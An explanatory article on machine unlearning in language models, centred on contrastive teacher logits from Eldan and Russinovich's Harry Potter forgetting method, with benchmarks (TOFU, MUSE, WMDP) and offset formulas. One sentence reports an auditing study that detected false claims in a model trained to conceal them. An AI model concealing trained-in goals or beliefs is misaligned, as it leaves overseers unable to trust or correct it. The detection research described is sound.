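# Contrastive teacher logits for generating forgetting targets in language models

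## Forgetting by training toward a replacement prediction

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. For large language models, that data is text, such as a novel whose author objects to its use, personal details that someone has a legal right to erase, or papers that would help a person grow a dangerous virus. Contrastive teacher logits are scores, computed with the help of the model itself, that estimate what a model never trained on the text would have predicted at each point in it. Further training then moves the model toward those estimates. This method is indirect, and the reasons for using it depend on what a language model computes and how the direct approach fails.

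### Logits, probabilities and targets

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits count. The probabilities also have to sum to one, which means that a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it.

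A small example will serve for the rest. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, set out to make a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta forget the Harry Potter novels, and one of their sentences is "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___". Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens, with invented numbers:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability if Ron's logit drops to 0 | Replacement target |
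|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 4 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hermione | 3 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Sarah | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| a | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Ron", the loss here is −log 0.70, or about 0.36. Training changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over a large amount of text. If a training step could change the logits directly, it would change each one in proportion to yᵢ − pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all the others. The logit for "Ron" would therefore rise, and all the others would fall.

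The target need not be a single token, though. It can be a whole probability distribution q, like the last column of the table, and then the usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows large when p gives very little probability to something that q favours. For the target and the model's probabilities in the table, it is about 2.5. The source of q is called the teacher, and the model that learns to match q is called the student. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe how researchers adapt this arrangement to forgetting by having the student copy a teacher that either never saw the unwanted text or was built to suppress it.

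### What unlearning asks for

The forget set is the text to remove, and the retain set is the text on which the model's behaviour should not change. The baseline model has learned both. The standard for success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) formally define the goal as finding, among the output distributions a method can reach, the one closest to the retrained model's.

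Developers avoid retraining a model without the forget set mainly because it takes so much computation. Eldan and Russinovich put the original training of their model at more than 184,000 GPU-hours (an hour of work by one graphics processor), while their forgetting procedure took about one. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually have no access to a commercial model's training data, so they cannot build the retrained model for comparison. Researchers get around this in experiments by teaching a model some new text in a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning. That round is small enough to repeat without the forget set.

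A retrained model can score above zero on questions about text it was not trained on. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the model trained on them scored 63.9 out of 100, and the model retrained without them scored 33.1, since some answers can be partly guessed. A method that drives the score to zero therefore overshoots, because the resulting model behaves differently from one that was never trained on the articles.

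### Why penalising the true token fails

Gradient ascent, the obvious way to make a model forget, negates the loss on the forget set, so that training makes the model worse at predicting each token that actually comes next. Eldan and Russinovich found that it gave poor results on the novels.

In the first example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is ___", and the next word is "Harry". Penalising that word damages the model's understanding of "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the books. Most tokens in any book are predictable from general knowledge of the language, so a penalty on every true token mostly penalises ordinary English.

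The other case is the sentence about the two best friends. The real baseline model gave nearly all of its probability to either "Ron" or "Hermione". If "Ron" is the true token and training pushes it down, "Hermione" becomes the most likely token, and the model has forgotten nothing. In the table, cutting Ron's logit from 4 to 0 raises Hermione's probability from 0.26 to 0.81. In practice, even lowering Ron's probability takes many steps, because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so the logit of a token at 0.99 barely moves at each step.

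Negated training is somewhat worse than the table suggests, because it also raises the rival's logit. Reversing the sign of the loss turns the step into pᵢ − yᵢ, so every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. In the example, Hermione's logit gains 0.26 for every 0.03 that Sarah's gains. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this as the squeezing effect, in which gradient ascent takes probability from unlikely tokens and concentrates it on the most likely one. The effect becomes stronger as forgetting proceeds and the penalised token becomes less likely.

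*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can unlearn a specific sentence and still give the same answer in different words. The paper used negative preference optimization, a gentler variant of gradient ascent that gives less weight to examples the model has already unlearned. When asked what language an invented author writes in, the original model answered with a full sentence containing the word "English". Unlearning reduced the probability of that exact sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." Plain gradient ascent instead made the model repeat the word "always", which earned perfect forgetting scores because it shares nothing with the right answer.

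The collapse happens because the negative logarithm of a probability has no upper limit, so a model trained to increase it never reaches a stopping point. In Lee and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent alone reduced the score on retain-set questions to 0, from 55.2 on the news articles and 66.9 on the books. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised the scores only to 27.3 on the news articles and 10.7 on the books. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research that used gradient ascent to remove examples from a collection of Enron emails with little harm, but the method has performed badly on bodies of connected knowledge, such as a series of novels.

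A better penalty would only partly fix this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that under softmax, probability removed from one output moves to others, and some of the neighbouring outputs that receive it may mean the same as the suppressed one. A training method therefore determines, by design or by accident, where the probability goes.

### The generic prediction

Eldan and Russinovich chose as their target what a model trained without the Harry Potter books would have predicted next at each position in the forget set. They called this the generic prediction. In the terms used above, it is the retrained model's probability distribution over the next token, given the original text up to that point.

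In the sentence "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is ___'", a model that had never heard of the books would still predict "Harry", because the name appears a few words earlier. The generic prediction agrees with the true token, so training toward it does not damage the model's ordinary English. In the sentence about the two best friends, the two disagree because nothing in the sentence reveals the names. The last column of the table shows a made-up generic prediction for that case. Training toward it changes each logit in proportion to qᵢ − pᵢ. Both friends' logits fall, Ron's by 0.65 and Hermione's by 0.21, while Sarah's rises by 0.47 and that of "a" by 0.39. These changes shrink to zero as the student's prediction approaches the target.

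After Eldan and Russinovich's procedure, the model named Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon", and in another sentence it named them Sarah and Emily. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero in 120 training steps, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. These continuations are fluent and uninformed, as desired. Eldan and Russinovich had no retrained model to compare against, so they could not check whether one would have given the same continuations.

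A refusal is one of several kinds of replacement that are easy to confuse with the generic prediction. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about the forget set with about a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". A model that was never trained on a subject will often guess, so a refusal is a new behavior and may not resemble ignorance at all. Maini and colleagues add that an observer cannot tell from a refusal whether the model still contains the information.

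Qiu and colleagues mention methods that use a random target, the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This target is no better. Someone who knows nothing about Harry Potter still knows that a name or a description follows "best friends are", and training toward a uniform distribution removes that knowledge from the model along with what it knows about Harry Potter.

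Another method, which Ren and colleagues list as a separate family, trains the model on a false answer chosen in advance. A model trained to say every time that Harry's best friend is Sarah becomes confident in a new falsehood, whereas a retrained model would have spread its probability over several answers. A vaguer substitute does less harm. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had another language model write evasive but relevant answers, so that a question about how to contact a certain person got "conventional electronic communication channels" and no email address. On forget-set questions about invented authors, their model scored 4.76 out of 5 for fluency, against 1.03 for gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. This is good evidence for giving the student a replacement answer to learn, but weaker evidence about ignorance, because the evasive answers were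 not matched to what a retrained model would produce.

The generic prediction is the right target, but the only model that could supply it directly is too expensive to train, so we have to estimate the prediction. Making a model more ignorant is hard, but making its predictions better informed is easy, and comparing the better-informed predictions with the baseline ones shows which tokens the extra knowledge favours. Contrastive teacher logits start from the baseline model's logits and lower those of the favoured tokens by some multiple of the difference. Eldan and Russinovich got their better-informed predictions from a reinforced model, which they made by training the baseline model further on the forget set. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) used a single model twice, prompting it with one prefix to write as an expert on the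 subject and with another to write as a novice. Both methods assume that if extra knowledge moves the predictions in one direction, less knowledge would move them in the opposite direction.

### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from three public tests, and they do not measure the same thing.

TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns them all and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these ratios with that of a model trained only on the retain set. The p-value is the forget quality. Below 0.05, the two models are distinguishable, while a high value means that the test found no difference,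 though one may still exist. None of the four original baselines exceeded 0.05 on the 1% task, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which also uses differences between logits, reached 0.99.

MUSE checks six things: word-for-word recall of the forget set, recall of its facts, privacy leakage, performance on the retain set, and how well a method copes with larger forget sets and with repeated requests. The privacy score rests on an attack that tries to tell forget-set text from similar text that the model never saw, with the attack's success summarised by a number called the AUC:

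PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A value near zero is good. A large negative value means that traces of the text remain. A large positive value means that the model now assigns the text an abnormally low probability, which also reveals that the text was in the training data.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose questions that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't contain it. The published conference version has 3,668 questions. A successful forgetting method lowers accuracy toward the 25% expected from random guessing while keeping scores on general tests steady. WMDP includes no comparison with a retrained model, so it can show that a model no longer picks the right answers but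 not that it behaves like one that never learned them. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses WMDP's own collection of papers as the forget set and text from Wikipedia as the retain set.

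## Comparing a model with itself after further training on the text

Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, introduced the method in 2023 in *Who's Harry Potter?*. Most earlier research on unlearning concerned classifiers, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown an effective technique for models that generate text. Copyright was one of their main concerns. On Microsoft's research blog, they cited several reports that Meta had trained Llama 2 on books3, a dataset containing the Potter novels, many other copyrighted books and some novels by one of the two researchers. The model had learned the series well enough to continue the opening "When Harry went back to school that fall" with a detailed story set in J. K. Rowling's world.

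### What further training reveals

Eldan and Russinovich used the chat version of Llama 2 as their baseline model. The reinforced model they made from it had deeper and more accurate knowledge of the Harry Potter series. More usefully, it tended to complete prompts with material from the books even when the prompts hardly mentioned them. It completed "His best friends were" with the full names of Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", although neither prompt contains a name or a place from the novels.

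This probably happens because all of the training text concerns one fictional world. A model can reduce its average loss on such text by making that world's vocabulary likelier in every context, and nothing in the text penalises this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured an effect of this kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its logits, before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. On the first few tokens of random web text, the average difference in activations already pointed to the subject. An AI agent that received these differences and could try five prompts on the models identified the broad subject for 30 of 33 fine-tuned models (91%). An agent with fifty prompts but without the differences identified it for 39%.

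Minder and colleagues then cancelled the shift by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction to the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested and lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them. The shift therefore looks like a form of overfitting that helps on the fine-tuning subject and does some harm elsewhere.

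Similar evidence exists for logits, which the unlearning method compares. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original over general web text and subtracted the original's logits from the fine-tuned model's. At each position they kept the tokens whose logits had risen most (they recommend keeping 100), then counted which tokens appeared most often. The most frequent ones tended to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. They also tried a much harder case, a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about how AI systems score answers and then trained to conceal them. The method still found tokens related to at least a third of the claims.

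The difference also reflects features that have little to do with content. Kocher and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and code comments, and sorted the raised tokens into groups that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. A reinforced model may likewise favour a book's layout and style along with its facts.

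How well this carries over to unlearning depends on how new the training text is to the model and how narrow it is. These experiments mostly trained models on new material, whereas Llama 2 had already learned the novels, so further training had less room to change its predictions. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject, the traces in the activations shrank considerably. Logit differences were more robust. Kocher and colleagues found that these differences revealed more relevant tokens than activations did at every mixture they tried, up to two parts general text to one part subject matter. Still, adding general text when training a reinforced model, a normal precaution against damaging it, probably makes the comparison less informative.

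To get from the reinforced model to a target, consider the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw ___". Both models give their highest scores to "Ron" and "Hermione", but the reinforced model scores them higher still. A word that fits only because of general English has no such reason to gain. Let b be the baseline model's logits at some position in the text and r the reinforced model's logits at the same position. Eldan and Russinovich's first formula was

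target = b − α(r − b)

The quantity subtracted from b is the offset, and the positive number α is the offset strength. Tokens that gained from the further training go down, and tokens that lost go up. They preferred a version that only ever lowers tokens:

target = b − α · ReLU(r − b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They report that this clipped offset seemed to work better than the linear one, but give no figures.

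### The recipe

The forget set had 3.1 million tokens, of which 2.1 million came from the original books and 1 million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The procedure trains on this material twice, starting from the same baseline model each time.

| | Reinforced model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Baseline model | Baseline model |
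| Input | Forget set | Forget set |
| Token to predict | The true next token | The replacement label |
| Passes over the text | 3 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Eldan and Russinovich calculated the labels between the two rounds of training. They split the text into blocks of 512 tokens and ran the models on each block to get their logits at every position. They then combined the logits with an offset strength of 5 and used the highest-scoring token as the label. Because this is a hard label, consisting of a single token, the other combined scores are not used in training, and the offset strength matters only if it changes which token scores highest.

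The second round then trains the baseline model to predict these labels from the original text, with the names left in. The model learns to produce a generic word in the contexts that used to prompt a Potter word, for instance after a paragraph about Hermione and Ron. The reinforced model is not needed after the labels are generated.

Eldan and Russinovich say that about 150 gradient steps are enough for the forgetting stage. Each step covers 128 blocks, or about 65,500 tokens. At that batch size, training the reinforced model also takes about 140 steps. Microsoft's page for the released model lists 120 steps, 4 million tokens and half an hour on four A100 GPUs, which is two GPU-hours, while the paper's abstract gives about one. Neither figure appears to include training the reinforced model, which would roughly double the total, but even then the compute is tiny compared with that of the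 original training.

### Where the algorithm differs from the equation

The paper's pseudocode for the procedure, Algorithm 1, does not match the equation. The difference comes from name replacement, the second ingredient of the method. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated ordinary substitutes for about 1,500 distinctive expressions in passages from the books, such as "Jon" for Harry and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. The baseline model's predictions on the text with these substitutes then serve as a first estimate of the generic prediction.

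Let n be the baseline model's logits on this altered copy, matched up position by position with the original. Algorithm 1 computes

target = n − α · ReLU(r − n)

where r still comes from the reinforced model reading the original text. The equation has b in both places where the algorithm has n. The paper's own summary of the steps tells the reader to combine the logits "according to equation (1)", so it is easy to miss that the starting point has changed, and with it the yardstick for the offset.

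The substitution changes what the offset measures, because

r − n = (r − b) + (b − n)

The equation uses only the first bracket, which is the effect of further training. The second bracket is the effect of the names on the baseline model. If the names alone already make the baseline model nearly certain of a Potter word, further training adds almost nothing, but r − n is still large.

In the four-token example, the baseline logits for "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___" were 4 for Ron, 3 for Hermione, 1 for Sarah and 0 for "a". Suppose further training adds 0.2 to the logits for Ron and Hermione, and that on the altered copy, which begins with "Jon", both have a logit of 0 while Sarah has 3. With an offset strength of 5, the equation still gives Ron the highest value, 4 − 5 × 0.2 = 3. The algorithm gives Ron 0 − 5 × 4.2 = −21, so Sarah becomes the label.

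"Sarah" would have been the label in this example even without an offset, because it already has the highest score on the altered copy. The comparison with the reinforced model can change the label only where the altered copy still reveals the books. That must happen fairly often, because a story about an orphan with a scar at a school for wizards is recognisable under any names, and the baseline model may go on predicting words from the novels. If the reinforced model scores those words even higher, the offset lowers their scores. This would explain why using the altered copy and the reinforced model together works better than using either alone, but the paper does not test this explanation.

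Using predictions from an altered copy of the text as labels can teach the model to be inconsistent. If the copy replaces "Harry" with "Jon", the label for the blank in "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is ___'" is "Jon", so the model learns to change a character's name mid-sentence. Eldan and Russinovich saw such inconsistencies in practice. To address them, they excluded a replaced term from the loss after its first appearance in a block and lowered the scores of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

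### How much the model forgot

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts, each based on a random 300-word passage of the books. Each prompt hints at the series without naming it and leaves the model to finish the sentence. GPT-4 then sorted the model's completions into four classes: those with names or details unique to the books, those that bring in wizards or similar themes unprompted, possible lucky guesses, and those that show no familiarity with the books. Only the first two classes counted toward the score, and the first had five times the weight of the second.

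The paper does not explain how the researchers scaled the total. If they divided it by the number of prompts or by the highest possible total, a score of 0.007 means that at most ten of the 300 completions counted toward the total. GPT-4 was also an inaccurate judge. The researchers relied on it while searching for good settings, but inspected the final model's completions by hand.

A second score used the model's probabilities directly. For 30 prompts, the researchers marked each plausible next token as specific to the books or generic. The score is the total probability of the specific tokens, averaged over the prompts.

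The table shows both scores, along with accuracy on seven standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The last column gives the results for a model trained with name replacement but no offset.

| Measure | Baseline | 20 steps | 120 steps | Name replacement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | same as full method |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | not reported |
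| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

Most of the forgetting took place in the first 20 steps, when the general tests had hardly moved. By step 120 the model had lost an average of 1.4 percentage points on those tests. The completion score had already reached 0.007 at step 80, so the last 40 steps bought only a small further drop in the probability score, from 0.011 to 0.006, while every general test slipped slightly. (The accuracies on Microsoft's page for the released model match those for step 80, although the page gives the number of steps as 120. The two sets differ by less than a point.)

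The probabilities of individual words fell at very different speeds. After a prompt about the headmaster that ended in "Professor", the probability of the first token of "Dumbledore" fell from 0.72 to 0.13 in 20 steps and to zero by step 40. The probability of "forehead", in a sentence about a scar, started near 1 and was still 0.19 at the end.

These are good results for so little computation, but they depend on prompts and judgments that Eldan and Russinovich, who invented the method, supplied themselves. They acknowledged that more devious questioning might bring out knowledge their prompts missed, reported a few leaks, and released the model so that others could try to break it. They also ran the method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the Potter material to its training. The original Phi-1.5 could have served as a rough stand-in for a retrained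 model, which they lacked for Llama 2. They report only that the results were similar in kind and give no figures.

### What each ingredient does alone

The paper also tests the two ingredients separately, and the comparison with the reinforced model works poorly on its own. With no names replaced, the altered copy is identical to the original and Algorithm 1 reduces to the equation. No combination of settings lowered the completion score "by more than a factor of 0.3". This could mean that the score fell by at most 30%, to about 0.20, or that it never fell below three-tenths of its starting value, which is about 0.09. Both figures are far above 0.007. On some basic prompts, including the one about Harry's best friends, this version had no effect.

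Name replacement alone did much better. After a search for suitable settings, it produced a model that matched the full method's familiarity score. However, this model lost more general ability, dropping an average of about 3 points on the seven tests, compared with 1.4 for the full method. It lost over 5 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The reinforced model in the 2023 paper was therefore useful but secondary, because it roughly halved the loss of general ability, while name replacement could already produce forgetting without it.

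Eldan and Russinovich offer two explanations for why the comparison is weak on its own. The first is that further training sometimes swaps the ranking of two words from the books. In a passage where Harry leaves Dumbledore's office and sets off to find a friend, the baseline model might rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, reverses the order. The offset then lowers "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely. The second is that when a passage already names major characters, the baseline model gives the Potter completion a probability close to 1, so further training barely changes it.

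The second explanation suggests that the method often compares the two models where they differ least. The reinforced model differs most clearly from the baseline on prompts that barely mention the books, because the baseline does not strongly favor any continuation there, so further training can shift its predictions more. But the method computes its labels on the text of the books, where familiar names appear constantly. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem by measuring the offset against an altered copy of the text with the names removed.

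Lee and colleagues later included a modified version of the comparison in the MUSE benchmark. This version doesn't replace names or train a student model. Instead, at each step of text generation, it subtracts the baseline model's probabilities from the reinforced model's, multiplies the difference by α, and subtracts the result from the baseline model's probabilities. The formula has no ReLU, and the reinforced model is trained for ten passes over the text.

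On the Potter books, this version reduced word-for-word recall from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. On questions about the content, its score fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9. A likely reason for the gap is that a single different word tends to make the rest of a long quotation diverge from the original, whereas a short answer stays correct as long as its one important word remains the most probable. In the 2023 ablation, a comparison without name replacement also left most of the knowledge of the novels in place.

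Other researchers took up only the other half. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 method as name replacement followed by fine-tuning and omits the reinforced model. The original paper refers readers to a code repository for technical details, but Liu and colleagues report that the code was not available, so they rebuilt the method from their own understanding of it. A score that a later paper gives for "Who's Harry Potter" can therefore come from either half of the original method, and it is seldom good evidence of how the two halves perform together.

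Liu and colleagues also improved on name replacement by averaging the predictions over as many as 20 substitute names, prompting the model to use its knowledge of the substitute person, and changing the substitute's name back to the original in the predictions. In tests of forgetting 10% of the invented authors in TOFU, their rebuilt version of the 2023 method remained statistically distinguishable from a retrained model. Their improved version matched the retrained model most closely of all the methods they tested, without using a comparison to a reinforced model.

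### Doubts about other kinds of text

Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the Potter books were an easy subject. The books are full of invented words and distinctive names, which make their content easy to identify. GPT-4 also had prior knowledge of the series when it produced the list of substitutes. Their early experiments suggested that it could still find distinctive expressions in unfamiliar texts, and they thought that counting unusual word sequences might replace GPT-4 for this step, but they left a proper study for later.

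The method may also make a model forget too much. A model that unlearns the Harry Potter novels may lose what it learned from the Wikipedia article about them. *Who's Harry Potter?* assumes that a little extra training on the related material would restore that knowledge.

Eldan and Russinovich were most doubtful about non-fiction. A textbook has fewer unique terms than a fantasy series, and much of what a reader learns from it consists of ideas expressed in ordinary words. They did not know whether their method could remove that kind of knowledge, and they expected it to need changes.

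Later evidence on name replacement is encouraging as long as the subject is a person. Liu and colleagues had a model forget up to 100 real people, using their Wikipedia pages as the forget set, and their improved version of name replacement did well on forgetting while keeping other facts from the same pages. They left out celebrities, though, because information about them is spread over too many documents to remove without damaging the model, and Harry Potter is famous in the same way.

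The set of BBC news articles in MUSE is the nearest test of the comparison with a reinforced model. On it, Lee and colleagues' version forgot too much, the opposite of its fault on the novels. The score on questions about the forget set fell to 21.2, well below the retrained model's 33.1, and the score on the retain set dropped by almost half, to 28.3. With the novels, the retain set had lost only about 3 points. The difference between the two retain sets probably explains much of this. For the novels, Lee and colleagues used pages from a fan encyclopedia, which read nothing like the books. For the news, they divided a single collection of articles at random, so the forget set and the retain set share a style, a range of subjects and much of their vocabulary. Tokens that become likelier after more training on one half are often correct in the other half too, and the offset makes them less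 likely in both.

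## How the offset formula is chosen

Eldan and Russinovich preferred the clipped offset, but later papers have used both forms. With b for the baseline model's logits and r for the reinforced model's, the two targets are

linear: b − α(r − b)

clipped: b − α · ReLU(r − b)

Only the linear form raises any logits. The choice of formula determines where the freed probability goes and whether comparing raw logits rather than probabilities makes a difference.

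### The two targets as probabilities

A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a number that is the same for every token at that position. Shared numbers cancel in the softmax, so the linear target depends only on the two models' probabilities. If the baseline model gives a token the probability p_b and the reinforced model gives it p_r, then

target probability ∝ p_b · (p_b / p_r)^α

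The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so these weights still have to be divided by their total. An offset strength of 5 divides a token's weight by 2⁵, or 32, if further training makes the token twice as likely, and multiplies it by 32 if further training makes the token half as likely.

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and invented probabilities to complete the sentence "Harry went back to class where he saw ___". Further training on the story has led the reinforced model to rank Hermione above Ron.

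| | Ron | Hermione | friends | students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reinforced model | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Linear target, α = 5 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Clipped target, α = 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

For the linear target, the ratio p_b / p_r is 1.33 for "Ron", and its fifth power is 4.2, so the weight is 0.60 × 4.2 = 2.53. The other weights are 0.02 for "Hermione", 4.78 for "friends" and 5.39 for "students". Dividing each weight by the total, 12.72, gives the third row. The weight of "Ron" rose fourfold, and its share fell only because the weights of the ordinary words "friends" and "students" rose about 80 and 135 times.

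In the clipped target, only the weight of "Hermione" is lowered, from 0.30 to 0.02, because it is the only token that became more likely. The four weights now sum to 0.72, so dividing each by that total raises the other three by 39%, and "Ron" goes from 0.60 to 0.83.

Neither target is a good estimate of the generic prediction. The clipped target keeps "friends" and "students" in their original proportion of three to two, but it makes one of the two names more likely than before. If the student learns from hard labels, as in the 2023 recipe, its label here is "Ron". The linear target removes most of the probability from both names, but it also puts "students" ahead of "friends", only because further training on the novels happened to reduce the probability of "students" by a larger factor.

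### The linear offset in text generation

Researchers used the linear formula to steer a model's output during generation, without changing its weights, before anyone applied it to unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich do not cite this earlier work.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted a model to write less toxic text. They fine-tuned one model on inoffensive comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step they added α times the difference between the two models' logits to those of an ordinary model. They also tried a version without the expert, in which the ordinary model takes its place. If z stands for the ordinary model's logits and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the result is

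(1 + α)z − αz⁻ = z − α(z⁻ − z)

This is the linear offset, with the anti-expert in the position of the reinforced model. The term "anti-expert" can be confusing, because in unlearning it refers to the model with more knowledge of the material to be forgotten, whose preferences have to be removed.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The unmodified model produced something toxic at least once for 52% of the prompts. The anti-expert alone reduced this to 19%, and the full pair, with an expert and anti-expert of the same size as the base model, reduced it to 13%. The anti-expert alone also did more damage to the writing. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 52, compared with 32 for the pair. The variety of three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the pair.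 Liu and colleagues think the anti-expert alone probably did worse because an ordinary model contrasts with it less effectively than an expert does.

Their sentiment experiment bears more directly on the assumption behind unlearning, that one can extrapolate away from extra training. From neutral prompts, the unmodified model wrote positive continuations half the time. Steering it away from a model trained on negative film reviews raised this to 61%, and also steering it toward a model trained on positive reviews raised it to 94%. Steering away from negative text alone therefore made the model only slightly more positive. This is only a warning for unlearning, because forgetting requires removing a text's influence, which is less than producing its opposite.

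Image generation provides a second line of descent. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) combined an image model's prediction for a given label with its prediction for no label, and exaggerated the difference. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied this to language models and included a version with a "negative prompt", a text whose influence the user wants to avoid. If c is the prediction with the wanted prompt and n the prediction with the negative one, both as logarithms of probabilities, the formula is

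n + γ(c − n)

Substituting r for n, b for c, and 1 + α for the guidance strength γ gives the linear offset. An offset strength of 5 is therefore the same as a guidance strength of 6.

That is a high value for text generation. On most of their benchmarks, Sanchez and colleagues used a guidance strength of 1.5, which corresponds to α = 0.5. This raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but lowered it from 56.0% to 52.7% on the factual questions of TriviaQA. On arithmetic problems that the models solved step by step, a little guidance improved accuracy. With more guidance, the answers were still in a valid format, but more of them were wrong. These strengths are not strictly comparable with those in unlearning, because two prompts may change a model's predictions more or less than further training does.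 But the results suggest that a target made with a strength of 5 or more may be a poor source of text.

In *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025) tested the clipped offset on TOFU by using the target itself as the unlearned model. It scored low on both forgetting and general usefulness. A student trained on the same target, using only the forget set, did much better. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) also trains a student on its target, but uses a linear offset built from two auxiliary models.

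The linear formula's coefficients, 1 + α and −α, add up to one, so the target equals the baseline prediction wherever the two models agree, which helps limit damage. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same 1 + α factor in a formula for improving a model's answers, to separate the strength of the contrast from the overall scale of the logits. The clipped offset also returns the baseline prediction when the two sets of logits are identical.

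### Rare tokens and the plausibility cut-off

The linear offset is most dangerous for tokens that the baseline model considers nearly impossible. The example could include a fifth token, a scrap of computer code to which the baseline model gives a probability of one in a million. If further training on the novels reduced this to one in a hundred million, the ratio would be 100, its fifth power would be ten billion, and the token's weight would be 10,000. The other four tokens have a combined weight of 12.72, so the scrap of code would get 99.9% of the target probability. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of them implausible at any given position, and their tiny probabilities can change by large factors without noticeably affecting the model's ordinary output.

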